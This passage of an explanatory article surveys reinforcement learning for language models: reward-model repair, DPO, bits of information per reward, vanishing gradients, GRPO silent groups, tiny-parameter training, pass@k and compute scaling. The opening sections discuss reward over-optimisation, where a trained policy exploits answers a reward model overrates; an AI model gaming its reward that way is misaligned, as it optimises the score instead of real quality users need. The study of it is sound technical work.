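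Liu and colleagues also propose a repair that requires no retraining. A reward model of this kind turns a text into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score as a weighted sum, w · h. The researchers calculate how the lists for flawed answers that the model scored too highly differ, on average, from those for sound answers, then remove the part of w that responds to those differences. On the kinds of flaw it targeted, the repair raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average, a larger gain than further training on the same examples produced.

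The repair had side effects, such as lowering one model's score on hard maths questions from 36% to 29%. It also needs examples of each flaw, so it can only correct flaws that somebody has already found. And choosing between two finished answers is easier for a reward model than holding up during training, when a policy can try millions of answers and training reinforces any that the reward model still overrates.

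### Does it help to drop the reward model?

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, which makes an answer's probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging that formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

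The usual loss for a reward model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. If a person preferred answer A to answer B, DPO therefore reduces

−log σ(β log(π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / ρ(B|x)))

This raises the probability of A relative to B, measured against the reference policy. Training can use a fixed set of comparisons, so the model doesn't have to generate millions of new answers.

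But the policy still has to generalise from a limited set of human judgements, and it can do so wrongly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. The trained models' win rate followed the curve d(α − β log d), which Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. This curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic.

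Correcting for length during training changed the results but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models that stayed closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. DPO therefore does not prevent over-optimisation, although it removes the separate reward model and much of the sampling. In Lambert's view, its practical advantage is that developers can work with fixed KL distances, which makes the trade-off easier to manage.

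## How much does a language model learn from one reward?

A program that checks a finished answer returns one number, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. We can use information theory to measure this difference in bits. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so rarer events carry more.

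### Bits per token

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes the comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely, seeing the next one would provide about 16 bits of information. Knowing how common each token is reduces that to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, a model predicts the next token from context well enough that seeing it provides only about 3 bits.

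A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per episode. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a maths competition, and a later version used about 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per episode, the model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that an episode takes about a million tokens for long software tasks, which would lower the maximum to 0.000001 bits per token.

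This limit holds even though one update can change billions of weights. John Schulman sketches a proof in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of ways to train large models with fewer resources. In the policy gradient, ∇ log π(y|x) depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, so all the update's information about the grader's criteria must come through the single number R − b.

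When a question has exactly one right result, sampling more answers to it adds information slowly. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects short proofs on the subject, shows that the verdicts on K answers provide at most log₂(K + 1) bits, which is about 4 bits for 16 answers. This is because only one of the distinct results can be right, and a second answer with the same result adds no information.

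Schulman notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. EfficientZero, for example, also learned from its predictions of the next screen.

Ord cautions that the figures are maximums and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. Partial credit could provide more than 1 bit per episode, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Ord adds that the bits differ in value, because success at a task nearly always matters to the user, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does.

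Ord still expects a ratio this large to have practical effects. His best guess is that reinforcement learning can teach a narrow task in great depth but adds little breadth, so newer models will show fewer surprising, untrained abilities than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did. His separate claim in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that further gains need enormous increases in training, is based on benchmark results rather than this calculation.

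### The effect of the pass rate

A verdict provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a pass rate of p, it provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If someone shows the model the right answer instead, the model receives −log₂ p bits.

Suppose the model's chance of success, p, is 1/1000. Seeing the right answer provides about 10 bits, while a verdict of right or wrong provides about 0.011 bits on average. A success also provides about 10 bits, but it happens only about once in a thousand attempts, and each failure provides 0.0014 bits because failure was almost certain. A thousand attempts therefore provide about 11 bits, only slightly more than seeing the right answer once. When p is 1/2, the answer and the verdict provide 1 bit each.

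| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a verdict | Groups of 16 attempts with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.081 | 15% |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.081 | 15% |

The verdict can't provide more information than the right answer, because anyone who sees the right answer can also work out the verdict. It appears to provide more at high pass rates because the comparison is between an average over passes and failures and the surprise of one particular outcome.

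The last row matters because many practical uses need success rates above 99%, and Ord points out that verdicts provide little information at that level.

Self-play kept OpenAI Five near the middle of this table without any effort from its designers. But a maths problem doesn't get harder as the model improves, so developers have to find problems of the right difficulty.

### Why the gradient vanishes

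The pass rate also affects the size of the update. In the earlier example with two possible answers, let p be the probability of the right one. On average, the policy gradient raises the score of the right answer by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 1/2 and about 0.001 when p is 1/1000. Imitating the right answer raises its score by 1 − p, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.999 in the second, so imitation makes its largest updates when the right answer is rare.

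Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. Let V(x) be the model's average reward on a prompt x, and let s be the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers to that prompt. Then

size of ∇V(x) ≤ 6 × L × γ × s^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the network's token scores respond to a change in its weights. If all likely answers earn nearly the same reward, s is close to zero and so is the gradient, however poor that reward is. The theorem concerns the exact average gradient, so collecting more samples does not avoid the problem.

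To separate this effect from poor exploration, Razin and colleagues trained small networks on classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first taught each network to give several labels equal probability on each example. They then rewarded only one label per example, and for some examples it was not one the network had learned to give. Reinforcement learning made little progress on these examples in a reasonable time, while imitation quickly reached the maximum reward. They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that reducing s tenfold makes reinforcement learning at least about a hundred times slower but adds only a fixed amount to the time imitation needs.

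The team also trained GPT-2 and T5, two early language models, on seven text datasets. In three of them, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not help, but a short imitation stage did. On a dataset of questions about stories, the model imitated answers to 1% of the prompts for 40% of the usual number of steps. Reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full imitation stage. These models were small by current standards, but the result suggests that imitation comes before reinforcement learning partly because it gives the model some successes to reinforce.

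### Groups that teach nothing

In GRPO, a group in which every answer fails or every answer passes produces no update, just as in the earlier example with two answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this a silent group. With G answers, its probability is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With 16 answers per group and a pass rate of 1%, the probability that every answer fails is about 0.85, so only about 15% of groups provide any training signal. When the pass rate is below roughly 4%, most groups of 16 provide none.

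One right answer in a group is enough to make the group useful for training. Bay and Yearick prove that if k of the G answers are right, GRPO's update equals the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong answers, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. For one right answer in 16, this factor is 0.24, about half its maximum of 0.5. The factor is this large because GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Without that step, the factor would be squared, and its value for one right answer in 16 would be only about a quarter of its value for an even split. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the group provides no signal, and rescaling the rewards can't create one.

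Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups are from 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. About 44% of groups of 8 would be silent, and 32% of groups of 16. The model failed every attempt on 4% of the problems and passed every attempt on 7%, so even much larger groups would often be silent on those problems.

The share can grow during training, since problems the model has mastered also stop providing a learning signal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a run on competition maths with groups of 8 in which the share of steps with identical rewards rose from 54% early on to 62% near the end.

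If the developers use a KL penalty, a group of attempts that all get the same reward still changes the model, but only by pulling it back towards the reference policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) observed this on 190 problems that a small maths model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) gives an extreme example. A 1-billion-parameter model solved 0.08% of grade-school maths problems when its prompt described only the answer format. At that rate, a run with 6,400 groups of 8 would produce about 40 useful groups. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the pass rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups should be useful. The actual share was lower, 44% and 72% at the start of two runs, presumably because some questions were much easier than others. Training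 then more than doubled the model's accuracy.

Hou also trained the model on the bare question, where its pass rate was 0.23%. Each batch of 256 answers initially contained about 0.6 correct ones on average. One run reached 8.9% accuracy after 80 steps and was still improving, while another reached only 1.3%. The difference seems to have come from the few correct answers each run produced early in training.

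Silent groups do not explain every failure to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 prompts labelled "unlearnable" through five training runs. Their groups were silent 68% of the time, compared with 53% for prompts the model did learn. So the model received a usable signal on the "unlearnable" prompts about a third of the time and still did not improve on them.

### Why a few bits can be enough

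Language models often improve within tens to thousands of reinforcement learning updates, even though on these figures they should hardly improve. Hou's main runs raised accuracy from about 22% to between 47% and 50% in 200 steps. Those steps used 51,200 answers, so the verdicts provided at most 51,200 bits, or 6.4 kilobytes.

The best explanation is that these few bits concern the task itself, while most of the bits in pretraining do not. When a model learns from a written solution to a maths problem, every token counts in the loss, so the model has to learn whether the author wrote "so" or "therefore", how the author laid out the equations and which variable names the author liked. Only a few of the tokens determine whether the solution is right, and a reward based on the result depends only on those.

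*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea in terms of signal and noise. Features of an answer that affect its reward are correlated with the reward, and other features are not. When the model answers many times, the effects of the correlated features add up, while the effects of the other features tend to cancel out. Imitation learning has no reward to separate the two kinds of feature, so it must treat every token as equally important.

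Language models seem to need far fewer attempts than DQN, which started from random weights, because a pretrained model already has most of the skills it needs. The reward only has to adjust how the model uses them.

But training separates signal from noise only over many attempts. Within one episode, a word like "so" or "therefore" gets as much credit as any other token, which makes the update noisy even when the reward is accurate.

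Another argument for the same reply is less convincing. The argument is that training a model to imitate its own successful answers provides a correction at every token, so if more bits meant faster learning, imitation should beat reinforcement learning by a huge margin, and it doesn't. *sft v rl* shows that this imitation doesn't actually provide more bits. The model wrote those answers itself, so the only new information is which ones passed, which is still at most about 1 bit per attempt.

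Hou got better evidence by reversing 10% of the verdicts at random. That removes roughly half of the information in each verdict, but the two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that exact verdicts produced. So the amount of information in each verdict did not limit this model, and what the verdict measured mattered more. When Hou rewarded the format of the answer and ignored whether it was right, the runs kept only 30% and 16% of the improvement.

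### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. Their run on competition maths used about 320,000 answers, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard correction for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million trainable numbers, which is more than enough to store that information. Training only these numbers worked as well as training all 8 billion weights.

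Morris and colleagues went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the strongest patterns already in W, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which different layers can share. Adjusting one of these numbers changes weights throughout the network in one fixed pattern.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, rewarding it only when its answer exactly matched the correct one. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters, and to 95% with 120. When the model was instead trained to imitate example solutions, accuracy reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. Other people wrote those solutions, so the comparison might change if the model imitated its own answers.

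The size of the improvement is uncertain. In another set of results, the model already scores 88.2% on these problems before training, compared with 91.8% after training 13 numbers and 91.7% after training every weight. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and five harder sets of maths problems.

| Model | Untrained | 13–16 numbers trained | 196–252 numbers trained | All weights trained |
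|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | – | 43.7% | 59.5% |

For the 7B instruction model, 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, and 196 gave 87%. The same 196 numbers gave less than a third of the improvement for the maths model, so the size of the change needed depends heavily on the starting point. (The scores for untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study, so the comparison is not exact.)

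Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, which is enough to store 26 plain letters. Everything the model learned from tens of thousands of verdicts had to fit in those 26 bytes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same technique to calculate limits on overfitting, because such a small update is too small to store the training problems.

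Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Llama models improved less, and generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five, Llama hardly improved. The researchers caution that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that the results may not extend beyond maths to fields such as science or creative writing.

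### Improvement from random rewards

A model can even improve when its rewards contain no information about which answers are right. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard maths test but changed Llama's score little or lowered it. The study attributes such results to test problems leaking into Qwen's pretraining data.

Leaked problems cannot be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found the same effect on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. They then trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written those answers, the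 earlier one gained 2.9 percentage points on average over 16 runs, and the later one gained 13.7.

Accuracy rose much more in the best single run, from 13.5% to 80%. But picking the best of 16 runs requires measuring their accuracy, and that choice provides up to 4 bits of information about correctness. The average gains don't depend on such a choice.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve accuracy, since the basic policy gradient they produce is zero on average. One proposal is that GRPO's cut-off on large updates favours answers that were already likely. Mao and colleagues point instead to the starting model and the prompt. They replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and in one run accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never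 exceeded 23%. Random updates apparently sometimes strengthen useful behaviour that the instruction triggers.

The starting model also matters when the rewards are accurate. Two versions of OLMo 2 both solved 3.5% of the problems before training, but with the same training they reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The pass rate therefore doesn't determine how much a model can improve, even though it determines how much information a verdict provides.

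### New facts and existing skills

The information argument limits how much a model can learn about the reward from each attempt, but not how useful that information is or how much the model's performance changes as a result. How much the limit matters depends on what the model still has to learn.

Suppose a model has to learn a random ten-digit phone number, which contains about 33 bits of information. One sentence of text can supply all of them. With pass-or-fail rewards, a model that guesses at random would succeed on average once in ten billion attempts, so in practice it would never learn the number.

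Suppose the model already knows two ways to solve a type of problem, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 40% of the time. Identifying the better one takes one bit of information. Only about a hundred attempts, split evenly between the two methods, would be needed for the difference in their pass rates to reach two standard errors. If the model had been using both equally often, switching to the better one could raise its pass rate from 50% to 60%. But if each attempt takes a million tokens, learning that one bit takes 100 million tokens.

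## What do language models gain from more reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable by training it to choose the better of two methods it already knows, but this doesn't teach it a new method. Researchers disagree about whether all the gains from reinforcement learning come this way. If they do, the starting model limits how much training can improve it.

### Pass@k and the base model

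One way to measure the gain is to give a trained model and its *base model*, the same model before reinforcement learning, many tries at each problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model with pass rate p on a problem has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k shows what share of the problems a model can solve at all.

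The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model has a pass rate of 5% on each of 100 problems. Training raises the pass rate to 50% on 80 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 20.

| Tries (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80% |

The trained model is eight times as accurate on a single try, but from 32 tries onwards the base model solves more problems.

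In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. On every maths benchmark, the trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. One trained model led its base model by almost 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind as k grew. Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results.

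Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce the solutions found by the models trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new solutions.

Lucky guesses could distort these comparisons. Answers on AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On grade-school maths, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is too few problems to conclude much from.

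### Why training can widen or narrow the range

Longer training on more varied tasks has given a different result. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 updates on a mix of reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. ProRL also used a KL penalty and controls on output diversity, which may have preserved rare strategies.

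In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 maths problems, then tested them on many kinds of task with up to 1,024 tries. The most common result, especially in maths, was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

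At large k, the result depends mostly on problems with very low pass rates. If training raises the pass rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of solving it within 1,024 tries rises from about 10% to 87%. The problem looks newly solvable, although the base model could already solve it. If training lowers the pass rate by the same amount, the model appears to have lost the ability to solve the problem. So a change in pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has learned a new method or forgotten an old one.

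Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods used in the answers, using 240 questions with 16 answers from each model. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is much faster. But with only 16 answers per question, a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from its answers about 44% of the time.

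They explain the mixed results with a model in which a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose the base model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only A and B work on the training problems. With a very weak KL penalty, training removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so the policy uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. New tasks that A or B can solve become easier, and tasks that need C become impossible. With no penalty, only A remains, because it was initially the most common. AlphaStar's KL penalty preserved variety in much the same way.

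Imitation narrows the choice differently, because a model whose example solutions all use B learns to use only B, whatever it tended to use before. This fits what happened when Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma and Qwen models to imitate solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside maths, while Qwen, whose usual solutions were presumably closer to the larger model's, improved on some. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting, and the same training often made one model better at a task and the other worse.

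The random-reward experiments on Qwen and OLMo also suggest that the base model is important, since a model can't learn how to find right answers from random rewards. But those experiments can't show that accurate rewards do no more than random ones.

### Reliability over long tasks

The distinction between adding an ability and making one reliable matters less when a task has many steps. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed about once in 140 billion tries. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 61% of the time. The model has learned no new method, but it can now do a task that it previously could not have completed in any practical number of tries.

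Pass@k on short problems would not reveal this, because a model with a 95% pass rate on single steps already solves practically all of them within a few tries. Improving to 99.9% hardly changes the score. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them. A model that detects its mistakes needs less accuracy per step, and training can also reward detecting them.

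Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of thinking, including many in the research group METR's tests. Epoch AI attributes this largely to models learning to make good use of longer outputs.

### A task that prediction alone does not solve

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which reinforcement learning teaches the model no new method but takes it from guessing to a perfect score. The model must multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. Changing the sign of any one number flips the answer, so knowing only 49 of them doesn't help predict it.

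The training text contains short demonstrations, which give only the product, and long ones, which give the running product after each number. For −1, +1, −1, a long demonstration reads −1, −1, +1. Long demonstrations are easy to learn from because each step multiplies two known numbers, but short ones are practically impossible to learn from at this input length.

When a quarter of the demonstrations were long, the model learned to write long, correct answers a quarter of the time and to guess otherwise. It was right 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of the time when it sampled its answers, but only half the time when it always chose the most likely next token, even after more than 10 million training sequences.

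The reason lies in a single decision. The first token of a long answer is simply the first of the 50 numbers, and half of the short guesses happen to match it. After writing that token, the model must either stop or continue. Stopping has a weight of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and continuing has a weight of 0.25, so it stops, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. If the share of long demonstrations is p, continuing wins only when

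p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3

This matches both the threshold that Tsilivis and colleagues found in their experiments and the one they prove for a simplified model.

Reinforcement learning makes long answers more common because they always earn the reward, while short ones earn it only half the time. In the simplest version, the model generates answers and then imitates those that passed. Each round doubles the odds of a long answer against a short one. If 25% of answers start out long, one round raises the share to 40%, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1% would take six rounds, and starting from one in a million would take 19, if each round includes enough attempts to contain some long answers. In the experiments, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after training on far fewer sequences than in pretraining, and the answers grew from one token to 50.

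When the team switched to reinforcement learning before the model had learned the long method well, the answers got longer but the model sometimes failed to learn the task. Pretraining alone was enough when at least a third of the demonstrations were long, or when there were only 11 or 12 numbers to multiply. So reinforcement learning helps here by finding the rare good demonstrations without anyone having to pick them out. The team saw the same behaviour when it trained Llama 3 on a mixture of long and short solutions to maths problems.

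### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) measuring how performance grows during reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training. After an early phase, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

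C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 1,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate after 1,000 hours is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40. The table compares this recipe with a steeper one and with one that starts more slowly but has a higher ceiling.

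| GPU-hours | A = 0.6, B = 1, Cmid = 1,000 | A = 0.6, B = 2, Cmid = 1,000 | A = 0.7, B = 1, Cmid = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

With the first recipe, the last 90,000 hours add only about 0.03. The third recipe is worse than the first until about 7,000 hours and better from then on, so a short trial can lead researchers to choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice. Fitting the curve to the first part of a run helps avoid this mistake. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000.

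Several changes raised the ceiling:

- A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.
- Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a better result.
- Larger batches had the same effect.
- More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The machines that generate answers and the machines that update the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the extra precision shrinks that error.
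- Newer update rules, which limit how much a token counts instead of cutting off its update, did better than a popular variant of GRPO.

Other changes mostly affected speed. The clearest example was sending new weights to the answer-generating machines as soon as each update finished, which reduced idle time. Different ways of rescaling the rewards made little difference.

Choices that affect the ceiling are not cleanly separated from those that affect speed. Khatri and colleagues' abstract lists the choice of training problems among the things that mainly affect speed, but one of their experiments found a higher ceiling after they dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. When they combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. For example, going back to the older update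 rule slowed learning, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. Apparently, a fix that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe can do little to raise the ceiling of a strong one.

The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of training problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. Even for a single run, the ceiling is hard to predict from early results. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to their first 200 updates, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued training to update 350, the run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code flattened. Predictions for programming and planning tasks were less reliable than those for maths.

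### Training longer or thinking longer

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares two uses of compute: doing more reinforcement learning, and letting the finished model write a longer chain of reasoning each time someone runs it. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale covering a hundredfold increase.

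A hundred times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundred times more training raised it from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase in training therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart roughly matches this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training across o1 and its successor o3.

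Ord also uses earlier estimates that 1,000 times more thinking improves a model about as much as 100 times more pretraining, the usual increase from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning again needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, the same improvement would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

At first, these gains took little extra compute, because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected that a further increase of 10 or 100 times might bring another jump or two in reasoning, but that scaling after that would no longer be possible with little added compute. In his view, pretraining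 had stalled, and longer thinking was the main way left to turn compute into performance.

Ord said that this poor scaling fits the small amount of information in each reward. One objection is that a constant inefficiency shifts a curve without flattening it. Suppose the score grows as a + b log₁₀ C. If a less efficient method needs 10,000 times as much compute for the same result, its score is

a + b log₁₀(C/10,000) = a − 4b + b log₁₀ C

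The line is lower but just as steep, so each further tenfold increase still adds b. Inefficiency can explain a flatter line only if it grows as training continues.

Each update could require more compute as answers get longer. In DeepSeek's published run, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more updates. That would halve the slope. Ord's figures imply that reinforcement learning has about a third of the slope of pretraining, so longer answers could explain much of the gap, but not all. A developer could reduce the effect by limiting the length of answers.

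Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was weak. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and the slopes are estimated from a few data points. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though they tested it at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost.

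Ord had also warned that users pay for longer thinking every time they use a model. Epoch AI agreed, but estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

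### The forecast and the progress of 2026

Progress in pretraining resumed after stalling. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

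The same record supports Ord's description of the earlier years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. He also reports that Ord suspects the sudden change is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test used a small amount of text.

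Comparisons between individual models also suggest that the later stages of training mattered a lot. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

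In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic has clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter there noted that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

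Ord put the pretraining of models like o3 at about 10²⁵ operations. A total below 10²⁶ leaves no room for a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which is consistent with Ord's claim that such an increase is out of reach. However, the progress made in 2026 contradicts his expectation that gains would depend mainly on longer thinking once reinforcement learning could no longer be scaled up easily. Better algorithms and better pretraining supplied much of the progress that he thought would have to come from longer thinking. Developers don't publish their figures, so it is unknown whether they have used up the 10- to 100-fold increase that he thought was left.

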